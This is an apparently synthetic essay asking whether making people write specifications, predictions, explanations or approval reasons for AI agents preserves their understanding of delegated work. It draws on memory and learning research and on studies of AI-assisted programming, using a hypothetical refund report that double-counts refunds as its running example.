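# Does making people articulate their requests to AI preserve their understanding of delegated work?

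## What people can be made to articulate, and what counts as understanding

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as reading files, querying databases, writing and running code, and sending messages. Delegated work is a task that a person hands to an agent while remaining answerable for the result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, which raises the question of who accounts for the outcome. A person who has to account for an outcome generally needs to understand it, but may not if they didn't carry out the steps. One proposed remedy is to slow people down deliberately, by having the tool wait until they have written a plan, a forecast, an explanation or a reason. Whether this helps depends on what the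 person has to write and on what counts as understanding.

Suppose an analyst at an online shop types a request to an agent on 10 June: "Build a monthly refund report by product category and email it to finance." The agent writes a database query, puts it in a script that runs on the first of each month, and produces a trial report for May. The trial looks sensible, so she clicks "approve". On 1 July, the first real report goes out. The finance manager replies that it shows $47,900 in refunds for June, while the payment provider's statement shows $41,300. Nobody knows yet that the script caused the discrepancy by counting some refunds more than once. To find each refund's category, the script matches the refund to every product in the order, so a single $60 refund on an order with three products counts as $180.

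Articulation means putting a goal, plan, prediction, explanation or reason into one's own words. Clicking on someone else's words or recognising them as right does not count. By that standard, the analyst articulated one sentence. Her company could have set up the tool to prompt her for more at four points.

### Four texts she might have had to write

Before the agent starts, the tool could require the user to write a request specification that states the goal, the constraints, the parts of the job and how to tell when it is finished.

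> Finance uses this to decide how much cash to hold back each month. Count a refund in the month the money leaves our account, not the month of the sale. Include partial refunds, but leave out orders we cancelled before charging. You may read the orders and refunds tables but not change them, and you don't need customer names. I want a query, a monthly schedule and an email. The work is finished when the total for May matches the payment provider's statement.

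*AM-Bench* (2026), a study of how agents behave when a request leaves things out, recommends much of this. It advises users to say which data the agent may open, which changes need approval, and whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or a finished one. The study drew these recommendations from its findings and did not try them out on users. The last sentence of the analyst's specification would have exposed the fault even if she had understood nothing, since anyone could have run the comparison. An improved product is therefore poor evidence that the person who asked for it is better informed.

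The tool could instead hold back the trial figures until she has predicted them.

> May refunds should come to about $40,000, since we sold roughly $800,000 and refund about 5 per cent of that. Clothing will be the biggest category. If a customer gets $60 back on an order of three products, the total goes up by $60.

Suppose the trial total is $44,800. Her first sentence is too imprecise to reveal the problem, because she will think $44,800 is close enough. The third would reveal it immediately if anyone tested the case.

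An explanation gate comes later, after the agent has done the work, and blocks the output from being used until the person has explained it acceptably.

> The script picks out last month's refunds, looks up each one's order to see what the customer bought, and adds up the amounts by category. The lookup returns one row per product, so a refund on a three-product order appears three times. Something has to stop the script from adding it three times, but I can't find what does.

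A lazier answer, such as "It collects the refunds and totals them by category every month", would be true but would only restate the request. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, built a gate meant to reject such answers. Participants are told: "Explain the causal logic of this block. How does it handle state updates?" A second AI model grades the reply from 1 to 5. Restating the code earns a 1, and passing requires a 3, which means showing how the parts interact and why. In the course-enrolment app that participants built, "you click the button and the course is added" would fail, while an explanation of why the app waits for the database to confirm before it changes the screen would pass.

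The remaining moment is a checkpoint, where an agent stops and waits for a person. The programmer Willison, in *Building effective agents*, quotes guidance from the AI company Anthropic that describes agents pausing at checkpoints for human feedback. Here the agent is about to schedule the monthly email, and the tool requires the person to give a reason for approving it.

> I approve this because the agent can only read our data, the email goes to three people in finance, and May looks like last May. I have not compared it with the payment provider's statement. If it is wrong, finance will hold back the wrong amount of cash for a month, and we can correct that.

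The reason is honest and perhaps sufficient, but it includes nothing about the lookup. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that human experts attach to their judgments a detailed rationale or a "pre-mortem", an advance account of what might go wrong. The analyst's last sentence is a small example of this. The researchers would reserve such demands for uncertain or important steps, since overseers who face too many requests may start approving by habit.

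The analyst supplies the words in all four cases, but with different amounts of help. When she writes the specification, she has nothing to copy and must decide for herself what a refund is. When she makes a prediction, it can be checked against the actual figure. When she explains, the agent's code is on the screen, very likely with the agent's own summary beside it, and she can borrow the phrasing. In real interfaces, it is even less clear whose words they are. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool that responds to a first request with editable fields for the message, the reader, the effect on that reader, the main objective and the depth. It then generates possible approaches and a structure, which the writer can accept, revise or replace. A writer is articulating when she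 fills in or rewrites the fields, but mostly choosing when she accepts the suggestions.

Approving a plan the AI wrote counts as choosing. Several agents offer a plan mode, which xAI's *Plan Mode* documentation describes as the agent drafting a plan for approval before it edits anything. Suppose the refund plan had read, "Match refunds to order items to get the category, then sum by month." The analyst would have approved it, because the first half, which contains the fault, looks like exactly what she wants. She can approve the plan as long as she finds nothing wrong with it, but to write it she would have to know that the shop assigns categories to products and not to orders, and she would then probably notice the problem of what to do with one refund that covers three products. People also tend to remember what they produced better than what they only read (the generation effect).

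Philosophers disagree about whether telling can pass on understanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out the dispute. Myles Burnyeat held that a speaker does not pass on understanding just by expressing it, as they would pass on a train time by stating it. Alison Hills's explanation is that understanding is an ability, and abilities are hard to transmit by talking. Their opponents point to a colleague who explains a late arrival with the word "traffic". The listener understands immediately because they already have the background. An analyst who had built a dozen such reports might likewise read the agent's plan and see the trouble. If that is right, reading a plan works best for experienced people, who need the help least. Practitioners also worry about whether explanations pass on understanding. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study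 of their accounts of losing track of their own systems, relays a warning that a plausible AI-written explanation need not leave any durable understanding.

### Five things called understanding

By 2 July the analyst may have kept some abilities and lack others. They come apart more easily than the single word suggests.

| Kind of understanding | A test for the refund report | Who could pass it and fail others |
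|---|---|---|
| Remembering the task | "What did you ask for, and for whom?" | The analyst, who recalls her request and never read the script |
| Knowing how the product works | "One refund, three products in the order: what does the report add?" | A manager who followed a good explanation but cannot write a query |
| Spotting errors | Say which of ten monthly editions contain a planted fault | The finance manager, who compares two totals |
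| Repairing or extending it unaided | Fix the total and add a column for postage, with the agent off | A colleague who deletes duplicate rows until the sums agree, with no idea why they arose |
| Keeping the general skill | Build a late-delivery report from unfamiliar tables, with no agent | A new analyst who has never seen the refund report |

Memory of the task is the easiest to test. Kewenig and colleagues asked people, three days after a writing session, "What topic did you write about in your [first/second] essay?", and accepted the answer even if someone had swapped the two essays. This is a minimal test, but an overseer who can't remember the task can't say whether the product is the one people wanted or who now relies on it. She can look up some of this in a file. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, uses "intent debt" for a lack of clearly stated goals, constraints and reasons, and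 "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of its shared grasp of how a system works. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) locates intent debt in missing documents and cognitive debt in people. A saved specification reduces intent debt even if the analyst who wrote it has forgotten it.

Knowing how the product works is more demanding. In the classic account, *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argues that a programmer who has the "theory" of a program can explain how its parts relate to the real-world matters it handles, justify why each part is as it is, and respond sensibly when someone wants it changed. He doubted that documents could convey this understanding. In one of his cases, a group extending another group's compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) had the full code, ample documentation and written design discussions. They still proposed patches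 that would have wrecked the design, and the original group saw the problem instantly.

Tests of this kind of knowledge often involve asking people what would happen if something were different. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had students build a small web game and then asked them which elements their own code contained, what a given piece of it was for, and how the site would behave if that piece changed. The overseer needs such knowledge because, as *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) points out, a developer can integrate AI-written code successfully without knowing which business rules must always hold. The analyst never connected one such rule, "one refund counts once", with the script, though she had not forgotten it. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) draws a similar contrast with Naur, who worried that a theory would disappear when the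 team dispersed. An agent's changes can go into use before anyone has formed a theory of them, so "preserving" is not quite the right word for understanding in such cases.

Asking her whether she understands the script would not tell us much about whether she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the psychologist Frank Keil's view that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly wrong. It also reports Henk de Regt's argument that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding.

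Researchers usually test error-spotting by planting faults. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) made small changes to working code, such as turning a plus into a minus or shifting a number by one, and recorded how many of the changes people found and how fast. They define a person's cognitive debt relative to a particular task. This suits the refund case, where the analyst may understand enough to present the figures but far too little to check the script, which would make her approval at a checkpoint a formality.

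Repairing or extending work takes action as well as judgment. Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI, put a fault into the app each participant had been building, and gave them thirty minutes to fix it. Balepur and colleagues asked their students to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win. Both are unaided tests, which measure what a person can recall, explain, detect or repair with the AI's help removed. The removal can be partial. Balepur's students kept a chatbot that gave only short, general help with syntax, because a complete ban is hard to enforce. People need to be able to work unaided when the agent is down, when the work is too confidential to share with it, or when it keeps failing at the repair.

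General skill is ability that carries over to later tasks. Balepur and colleagues distinguish tests of learning, which measure whether people have acquired such skill, from tests of understanding, which measure whether they can reason about and work with their own code. Tomašev and colleagues worry that future overseers may still be able to delegate work but no longer be able to judge the results, for which they will remain accountable. A study lasting a single afternoon will rarely detect this loss. Measuring it requires a new task and, ideally, a score from before the person began delegating.

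Warning people about the test would spoil several of these measures. Neither Oertel's team nor Balepur's told participants about the comprehension questions while they were working. Oertel's team withheld this specifically to keep people from studying the code more closely than usual. The analyst wasn't warned on 10 June either.

### Compared with what?

In a hypothetical trial, some analysts must explain the refund script before it runs. Their scores on an unaided test mean little until a researcher compares them with other people's.

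Researchers could compare people who delegate with analysts who write the script themselves. This would show how much understanding people lose by delegating and whether explaining makes up for the loss. But people working alone take longer and may not finish, so the groups would differ in more than who did the work. Some will also secretly use a chatbot. Balepur's team gave its comparison group the limited chatbot partly for this reason. Oertel and colleagues also tested people on code they had never seen, which provides a useful baseline by indicating how much anyone could work out on a first reading.

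A comparison with ordinary AI use tells a manager whether adding this requirement to an existing tool changes anything. Kewenig and colleagues chose it for that reason. Their comparison group had the same chat window and document editor, and could plan as carefully as they liked, but nothing prompted them to. Such a study measures the combined effect of everything the requirement adds. If the analysts who explain do better, the cause might be the explaining, the feedback on it, or just the extra minutes spent with the script in view.

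To separate the effect of explaining from the effect of the delay, a researcher needs a group that only waits. If explaining takes four minutes, the waiting group's "run" button should also stay locked for four minutes, with the same code on the screen and nothing to write. Any advantage the explainers still had would then come from explaining and any feedback they got on it. Sankaranarayanan compared a group required to explain with people who had no AI and people who used it freely, but had no group that only waited, and acknowledges that the friction itself may have contributed independently of the explanation requirement. A stricter version would have the waiting group read the agent's own explanation during those four minutes, to test whether people need to produce an explanation themselves or whether reading a good one for the same amount of time is enough.

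## What research on memory and learning predicts

Psychologists have made that last comparison since the 1970s, using single words instead of explanations. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave 24 students at the University of Toronto a stack of 100 cards. Half the students saw both words of each pair, such as "rapid – fast". The other half saw "rapid – f", knew that the missing word meant the same as "rapid", and had to supply it. Everyone said both words aloud. They then tried to pick out the second word of each pair from sets of three. The students who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their choices.

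The rule and the first letter kept students from choosing words they found easy to remember. Nearly everyone who saw "rapid – f" said "fast", so both groups had to remember the same words. The advantage also held when every student had exactly four seconds per card, so it did not come from spending longer on the task.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on delegated work. The word pairs were rhymes, such as "save" and "cave", and students were tested on either the word they had supplied or the cue on the card. Supplying "cave" improved recognition of "cave" but not of "save", even though students had to read the cue to find the rhyme. When students had to recall the words instead, supplying the rhymes raised recall of them from 61 to 68 per cent and recall of the cues from 51 to 53 per cent. With only 24 students, the researchers could not tell whether the difference between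 those two gains was real. On this evidence, the analyst who writes "Count a refund in the month the money leaves our account" should remember that rule because she produced it, but should remember much less of the query the agent wrote in reply, even if she read it.

### How large the advantage is

Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007), in a review also titled *The Generation Effect*, combined 86 studies and put the average advantage at 0.40 standard deviations. That would lift someone from the middle of a group of readers to just ahead of 65 per cent of them. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, combined 126 articles and found that people remembered 58 per cent of what they had generated and 48 per cent of what they had read. Larger samples showed smaller advantages, perhaps because small studies that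 found nothing went unpublished. The researchers' estimate for an infinitely large sample was still 8 points. The advantage also varied with the conditions:

| Condition | Read (% remembered) | Generated (% remembered) | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item itself | 46.8 | 59.1 | 12.3 |
| Details around the item, such as its source or colour | 52.5 | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| The same people read and generate | 45.6 | 60.0 | 14.4 |
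| Separate groups read and generate | 50.0 | 57.3 | 7.3 |
| Test straight away | 47.9 | 57.9 | 10.0 |
| Test after more than a day | 44.4 | 60.8 | 16.4 |
| No warning of a test | 45.8 | 58.3 | 12.5 |
| Warning of a test | 48.9 | 58.2 | 9.3 |
| Meaningless letter strings | 43.9 | 44.3 | 0.4 |

People remember items they generate better than items they read, but this generation effect is half as large when separate groups do the generating and the reading as when the same people do both. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) concluded that having the same people do both inflates the effect, partly because they divide their attention unequally between the two. McDaniel and Bugg (2008) list the generation effect among several well-known findings about recall that are less stable than they look. An office that made everyone explain every piece of AI work would resemble the experiments with separate groups,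 where the benefit is smaller. An office that required explanations only for risky tasks might get the larger benefit on those tasks, but some of it would come from people paying less attention to the rest.

The analyst's trouble began three weeks after she made her request, so the effect of delay matters. Generators' advantage over readers grew when the test came more than a day later, although only about 40 of some 800 comparisons involved a delay that long. McCurdy and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers recalled more than generators immediately, but two days later the generators had forgotten less and were slightly ahead. A researcher who tests people at the end of a working session might see no benefit, or even a loss, even if a test the following week would show a gain.

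People also remembered more when they had more freedom in choosing their answers. They remembered 64 per cent of the words they produced when given only a cue, 59 per cent when also given a rule, and 53 per cent when given a cue, a rule and some of the letters. The raters who sorted the experiments by freedom agreed only moderately with each other, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. If the pattern holds for requests to AI, people should remember more of a request they write in an empty box than of one they assemble from suggested fields, such as those in the writing tool that Kewenig and colleagues built.

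### Why producing something helps people remember it

The evidence does not support the idea that producing a word helps people remember it because it takes more effort than reading. McCurdy and colleagues found almost the same advantage for easy generation tasks (18 points) as for hard ones (17 points). They had to rely on how each study classified difficulty, so effort may still play some part. But this research offers little support for assuming that a more laborious form will leave people better informed.

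Hirshman and Bjork proposed that producing a word both makes it more distinctive in memory and strengthens its link to its cue. The results McCurdy and colleagues collected fit this account. People who produced the words themselves did better at recognising them, which depends mostly on distinctiveness, and at recalling them from a cue, which depends on the link. They also did better at recalling whole lists without cues, but by a smaller margin. For the analyst, the useful link would be between the rule "one refund counts once" and the step in the script that breaks it. To strengthen that link, she would have to produce something that contained both, and a request written before the script exists cannot contain the step.

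Slamecka and Graf considered a simpler possibility, that generating a word is just early practice at recalling it. A student who supplies "fast" retrieves a word she already knew, which may make it easier to retrieve again, but she learns nothing new. This would explain why people gain nothing from generating meaningless letter strings. It would also mean that articulating a request helps less with delegated work, where the most important facts are often ones the person never knew. The analyst, for example, knew what a refund was but not that the lookup returned one row per product.

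Later experiments are more encouraging. In *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*, people learned invented words for common English nouns, and those who generated the words did better than those who read them. McCurdy and colleagues cite studies in which schoolchildren and university students learned new material better by guessing than by reading, even when they guessed wrong, as long as someone then corrected them. Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) report that the benefit extends to trivia questions and some mathematical problems but can shrink or disappear. With arithmetic, for example, it depends on whether people retrieve the answers from memory. Producing something can therefore help people learn new material, but they need feedback and a way to connect the material to what they already know.

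### Which difficulties are worth having

In 1994, the psychologist Robert Bjork gave the name "desirable difficulties" to conditions that make practice harder and slower but improve later retention or transfer. The generation effect is one example, and spreading practice over several days is another. Many difficulties have no such benefit. According to *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (Bjork, 2016), requiring people to generate something helps only if their prior knowledge and the cues in front of them allow them to succeed.

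The same explanation gate could therefore help one person and waste another's time. The analyst half understood the lookup and could work out that something had to stop the script from counting a refund three times. A finance manager who had never seen a query would have no relevant knowledge to recall. He would probably paste in the agent's summary or keep rewording his answer until it passed. A long form for a routine request could be useless to both of them, because repeatedly filling in a date range doesn't make people think about what the report does.

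People are poor judges of which difficulties help them learn. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, showed people paintings by 12 artists, grouping some artists' works together and scattering the rest, then asked them who had painted pictures they had not seen before. Most participants did better on the artists whose works had been scattered, yet most thought grouping had worked at least as well. Grouping feels easier because each painting resembles the one before it, and people take that ease as a sign that they are learning. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, warn that teachers are prone to such illusions too, and that better methods often contradict both intuition and common practice.

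Users' complaints about a compulsory explanation are therefore weak evidence against it, and no evidence for it, because people also complain about steps that annoy them without helping them learn. To find out whether the explanation preserves understanding, an employer has to test people without the AI.

### Explaining, guessing and discovering how little one knows

Explaining a text requires more than filling in a missing word. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, gave 14 eighth-grade pupils a text about the circulation of the blood and had them explain each sentence to themselves as they went. Ten other pupils read the text twice. Between a test before the reading and one after it, the explainers' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the rereaders' by 22. One sentence in the text said that a wall divides the heart lengthwise into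 two sides. Having to explain that sentence may lead a pupil to work out that the wall keeps two streams of blood apart, which a pupil who is only reading may not stop to do. Explaining took longer than rereading, however, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

*Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 69 comparisons from 64 reports and found an average advantage of 0.55 standard deviations for learners who had to explain the material themselves. The advantage was smaller when the other learners were given an explanation to study. This comparison is more relevant to delegated work, because an agent can always explain what it has done.

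Sankaranarayanan bases the explanation gate on self-explanation and the generation effect. Chi's pupils were explaining true sentences in a school text, so each good explanation brought them closer to the facts. But a person who explains faulty code in an agent's script may invent a plausible reason for the fault and become more confident in it. Self-explanation should help people find errors when they compare the code with something they know independently, such as what a refund is, but it may not help when they have only the code to go on.

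Guessing can help people learn even before they have anything to explain. In *The Pretesting Effect*, Richland, Kornell and Kao (2009) had people read an essay about vision. Some first tried to answer questions about it, while others spent the extra time reading. In all five experiments, the people who had tried to answer did better on the final test, even though the researchers counted only the questions they had first got wrong. To check whether the questions had merely shown people what to look for, the researchers highlighted the same facts for the other readers, and in the last experiment showed those readers the questions without asking for answers. The people who had tried to answer still did better.

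This favours making the analyst predict the figures rather than showing her a list of things to check. But Richland's participants found the right answers in the essay, whereas the analyst will learn from her forecast about the $60 refund only if the tool runs that case and shows her the result.

Explaining something can also show people that they do not understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's remark about helicopters, mentioned in the previous section, comes from experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002) in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They asked 16 graduate students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 everyday devices and other mechanisms. After writing step-by-step explanations of how a few of them worked, the students rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil named the original overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

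Their later experiments compared different kinds of knowledge and found that people's confidence held up much better when they had to describe a procedure, such as how to bake biscuits, or retell the plot of a film. For delegated work, this suggests that what the tool asks people to write matters a great deal. An analyst who writes down what the report is for and what it should contain is doing something closer to describing a procedure. She can do it well without noticing that she doesn't know how the script works. If she has to explain the script, she is more likely to notice. Noticing does not repair her understanding, but she may then read the code again, ask a colleague or refuse to approve it.

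### Practice for the wrong test

A way of thinking about material that leads to better results on one test may lead to worse results on another. Morris, Bransford and Franks (1977), in *Levels of Processing Versus Transfer Appropriate Processing*, asked people about either the meaning or the sound of individual words. For example, people judged whether "train" fits into "The ___ had a silver engine" (meaning) or whether "eagle" rhymes with "legal" (sound). On a standard recognition test, they recognised 84 per cent of the words they had judged for meaning and 63 per cent of those they had judged for sound. On another test, which asked whether a new word rhymed with one from the experiment, they scored 33 per cent after judging meaning and 49 per cent after judging sound.

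Practice helps most when the later test calls for the same mental work, a principle called transfer-appropriate processing. The five kinds of understanding in the previous section call for different mental work. Explaining a script is good practice for answering questions about it, and predicting its output is good practice for noticing output that cannot be right. Neither gives the analyst much practice at writing queries, so neither should do much to maintain her ability to build a late-delivery report alone. Even within one script, she may explain the lookup and still be unable to change the monthly schedule.

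Beginners, though, often learn more from studying a good solution than from struggling to produce one. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*, Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) taught trainees in mechanical trades about relay circuits. At first, the trainees learned more from worked examples, which show each step of a solution. This advantage disappeared as they gained experience, and eventually they learned more by solving problems. Psychologists call this change the expertise reversal effect. A beginner solving a problem can use all her attention to find the next step and have none left for understanding why it works. An experienced person already knows the steps and gains little from reading them again.

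An agent's finished script with a clear explanation is in some ways a worked example. Studying it might well teach an analyst who has never written a query more than having to write a plan first, while a colleague with ten years' experience should learn more from writing the plan. This complicates the earlier suggestion that reading an agent's plan works best for experienced people, because they are the least likely to learn anything from it, even if they may be the most likely to catch a fault in it.

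### Expecting to need the knowledge

The most serious challenge to requiring people to articulate their requests comes from research on cognitive offloading, the use of a tool or a physical action to reduce the mental work of a task. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments with 172 students each. The students used a tablet to copy an arrangement of pictures of everyday objects from one window into another, and could see only one window at a time. They could memorise several pictures before switching windows, or look again for each picture and remember almost nothing.

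In the opening experiment, half the students had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original. They looked at it an average of 2.3 times per arrangement, compared with 3.6 for students who did not have to wait. The students who waited worked more slowly, but on a surprise test later in the session they put 7.1 of 12 pictures back in the right places, compared with 5.9 for the others. A further analysis suggested that they remembered more because they looked less often, not because they rehearsed during the wait. They did not have to put anything into words. The delay helped because they could avoid it by remembering. The analyst has no such reason to remember anything if her "run" button stays locked for four minutes whatever she does.

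In the last experiment, the researchers forced half the students to offload as much as possible by letting them copy only one picture at a time. Some students in each half knew that a memory test would follow:

| | No warning of a test | Warning of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Free to copy as they liked | 4.7 of 12 | 5.2 of 12 |
| Had to copy one picture at a time | 1.8 of 12 | 4.2 of 12 |

Having to offload badly impaired students' memory when they expected no test. When they knew about the test, the loss nearly disappeared, and their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of students who copied freely. They were still slightly worse at recognising which pictures they had seen.

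These results support a rival account, that people understand delegated work poorly because they don't expect to need the knowledge, and that putting things into their own words matters less. The warned students wrote no plan and gave no explanation, but they remembered the pictures because they knew they would need to. A company that accepted this account could drop the explanation gate and instead tell the analyst on 10 June that she will have to repair the script on 2 July with the agent switched off.

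Some of the recovery among warned students who had to copy one picture at a time may have come from extra time, since they spent about 45 seconds on each arrangement, ten seconds more than the unwarned students. They also knew exactly what they would have to remember, whereas the analyst can't know in advance which part of the script will fail. Grinschgl and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people typed trivia into a computer and a warning made no difference to what they remembered. Remembering where a picture goes is also very different from understanding a query, and an analyst who decides to understand the lookup may still fail to.

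The generation studies also limit how much the rival account can explain. In one experiment, Slamecka and Graf warned half the students that a test was coming, and the warning made no difference. In the articles that McCurdy and colleagues combined, a warning raised readers' scores from 46 to 49 per cent and left generators' scores at 58, closing about a quarter of the gap. This is probably because warned readers start using better methods of remembering, while generators already use one. If so, articulation should matter most when people do not expect to need the knowledge, as in most delegated work. The analyst, for example, had no reason to expect that she would ever open the script.

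Requiring an explanation may also act as a warning. Someone who has had to give one knows to expect a question on the next task and may read the code differently. A trial could separate the two effects by adding a group that is told about a later unaided test but doesn't write explanations. If that group did as well as the group that explained, the benefit would come from the warning. Oertel and colleagues cite the offloading experiments to justify keeping their own comprehension test secret.

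The rival account also fits what people do with the attention they save. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2023) gave people a second task to do alongside the copying and found that those who offloaded more did better on it. This is a benefit of delegating, but it suggests that the analyst will spend the time she saves on her other work unless something gives her a reason to study the script.

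### Predictions for the four requirements

The central prediction from most of this research is that specifying a request preserves memory of the goal more than knowledge of how the agent did the work. People remember what they produce, but the benefit hardly extends to surrounding material, and practice helps most on tests that resemble it. A person who writes a specification produces a goal, some constraints and a test of success before the agent has decided how to do the work.

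A specification also serves as a note, which complicates the prediction. Meyerhoff, in *Cognitive Offloading Impairs Memory Accuracy in an Intention Offloading Task*, tested 384 people on things they intended to do later and found that people who offload an intention remember it less accurately, although reminders help them carry it out. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, a review of similar research, reports that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start. An analyst who knows that the tool has saved her specification may therefore make less effort to remember it. Writing it should help her remember it and saving it should have the opposite effect, but none of these experiments shows which effect is larger. In practice, the harm matters little while she can still open the file.

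The predictions in the table below assume that the person knows enough to write something meaningful, gets feedback where the table mentions it, and expects no later test. They are best supported for memory, which most of the experiments measured. They are least supported for general skill, because the memory experiments mostly lasted an hour or so and people lose skills over months. The effect of writing a reason for approval is also hard to predict, since none of this research studied anything quite like it. That prediction rests only on the generation effect, by which people should remember the considerations they wrote down, but those may have nothing to do with how the product works.

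| Requirement | Should preserve | Should preserve little or nothing of | Basis for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request specification | Memory of the task. Also the ability to spot errors that break a stated rule or success criterion | Knowledge of how the product works; ability to repair it; general skill, apart from skill at framing a task | Generation mainly helps memory for what the person produced, and the person writes before the method exists |
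| Prediction of a result | Knowledge of how the product behaves in the predicted case; ability to spot results that contradict the prediction | Memory of the wider task; ability to repair the product; general skill | Guessing helps when the right answer follows, and practice at predicting suits tests of prediction |
| Explanation of the work | Knowledge of how the explained part works; ability to spot errors in it; some ability to repair it, if the person has enough background | Memory of who wanted the work and why; general skill at building something similar alone | Self-explanation connects new material with existing knowledge and exposes gaps, but explaining is not practice at building |
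| Reason for approval | Memory of the task as far as the reason mentions it, such as who receives the report and what happens if it is wrong | Knowledge of how the product works; ability to spot errors, unless the reason requires a check; ability to repair the product; general skill | A person can give a sound reason from the stakes alone, without thinking about the method |

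## How much understanding people lose when nothing is required of them

These predictions matter in practice only if people who delegate freely end up understanding less than they otherwise would. The best recent evidence comes from studies that let some programmers use AI as they liked and compared them with others who wrote code by hand or with less help.

### Learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short exercises in Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python every week, but none had used Trio. Everyone had written instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant that would write the complete, correct solution if asked. They had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

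Anthropic, Tamkin's employer, reports average quiz scores of 50 per cent for people with the assistant and 67 per cent for people without it. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average person with the assistant did worse than about three-quarters of the people without it. People with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

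The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. During the exercises, a typical person without the assistant ran into three errors, compared with one for a person with it. Some of those errors came from misusing the features that the quiz covered, so the people without AI had already practised what it tested. Shen and Tamkin think this practice helped, although they did not test that.

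Participants knew a quiz was coming. In the copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, such a warning almost eliminated the memory loss, but here a large gap remained. This counts against the idea that people understand delegated work poorly only because they don't expect to need the knowledge. It doesn't refute the idea, because everyone received $150 whatever they scored, and the researchers had told them to hurry.

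The quiz covered Trio in general rather than the code each person had produced, so it comes closest to testing general skill. This is a little like asking the analyst to work with unfamiliar tables after the refund report, except that the quiz came within minutes and involved no coding.

### Knowing one's own code

Balepur and colleagues tested people on what they had just made. Their 54 computer science students built a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited the files for them, and half with the limited chatbot, which left nearly all the writing to them. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did worse on most questions about their own code:

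| Question | With the agent (% correct) | With the chatbot (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements does your code contain? | 70 | 79 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59 | 96 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63 | 86 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74 | 75 |

When asked to recognise their own programs, the agent's users did little better than the 50 per cent they would have got by guessing between two snippets. Yet they were as good as the others at predicting what a change would do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, but neither group got more than about three-quarters of them right. They also suggest that the agent's users understood how the site behaved without knowing the code. That is plausible for a game, because anyone who plays it can see what it does. Such understanding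 is less reassuring for the refund report, because nothing on the page shows that the script counts some refunds three times.

When the students then had to extend their games with only the chatbot to help, the two groups did about equally well. The researchers estimate that the agent's users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less, a loss that would not be visible from the final scores alone. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers could assign students to a tool but not to a level of understanding.

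Oertel and colleagues had each of their 35 participants, who ranged from students to professional developers, write one short piece of code by hand and another with a chat assistant. For a third task, participants read only the description. They then searched for faults planted in the code for all three tasks. They found 88.5 per cent of the faults in code they had written, 80 per cent in code they had generated and 66.9 per cent in code they had never seen. By this measure, people who prompted the AI and checked its output kept roughly three-fifths of the advantage that comes from writing the code by hand. Participants also said they had recalled the original code for 59 per cent of the faults they found in their own work, but for only 34 per cent of those they found in generated code.

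For such small tasks, this trade-off may be worthwhile. The assistant cut programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, while the later search for faults took only 30 seconds longer. The more serious drawback was that people missed about one extra fault in twelve. That hardly matters in a throwaway program, but in a report used to decide how much cash a company holds back, the harm from one missed fault could far outweigh the ten minutes saved.

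The loss is harder to detect when people work on a system that someone else built. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without AI and then with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests, up from 4.2, and did the first part of the work in half the time. Their scores on questions about the application went from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application somewhat, so their scores might have been expected to rise. Copilot may have prevented their scores from rising or had no effect, and 15 people are too few to tell. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 people, which found no major difference in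 comprehension with and without AI.

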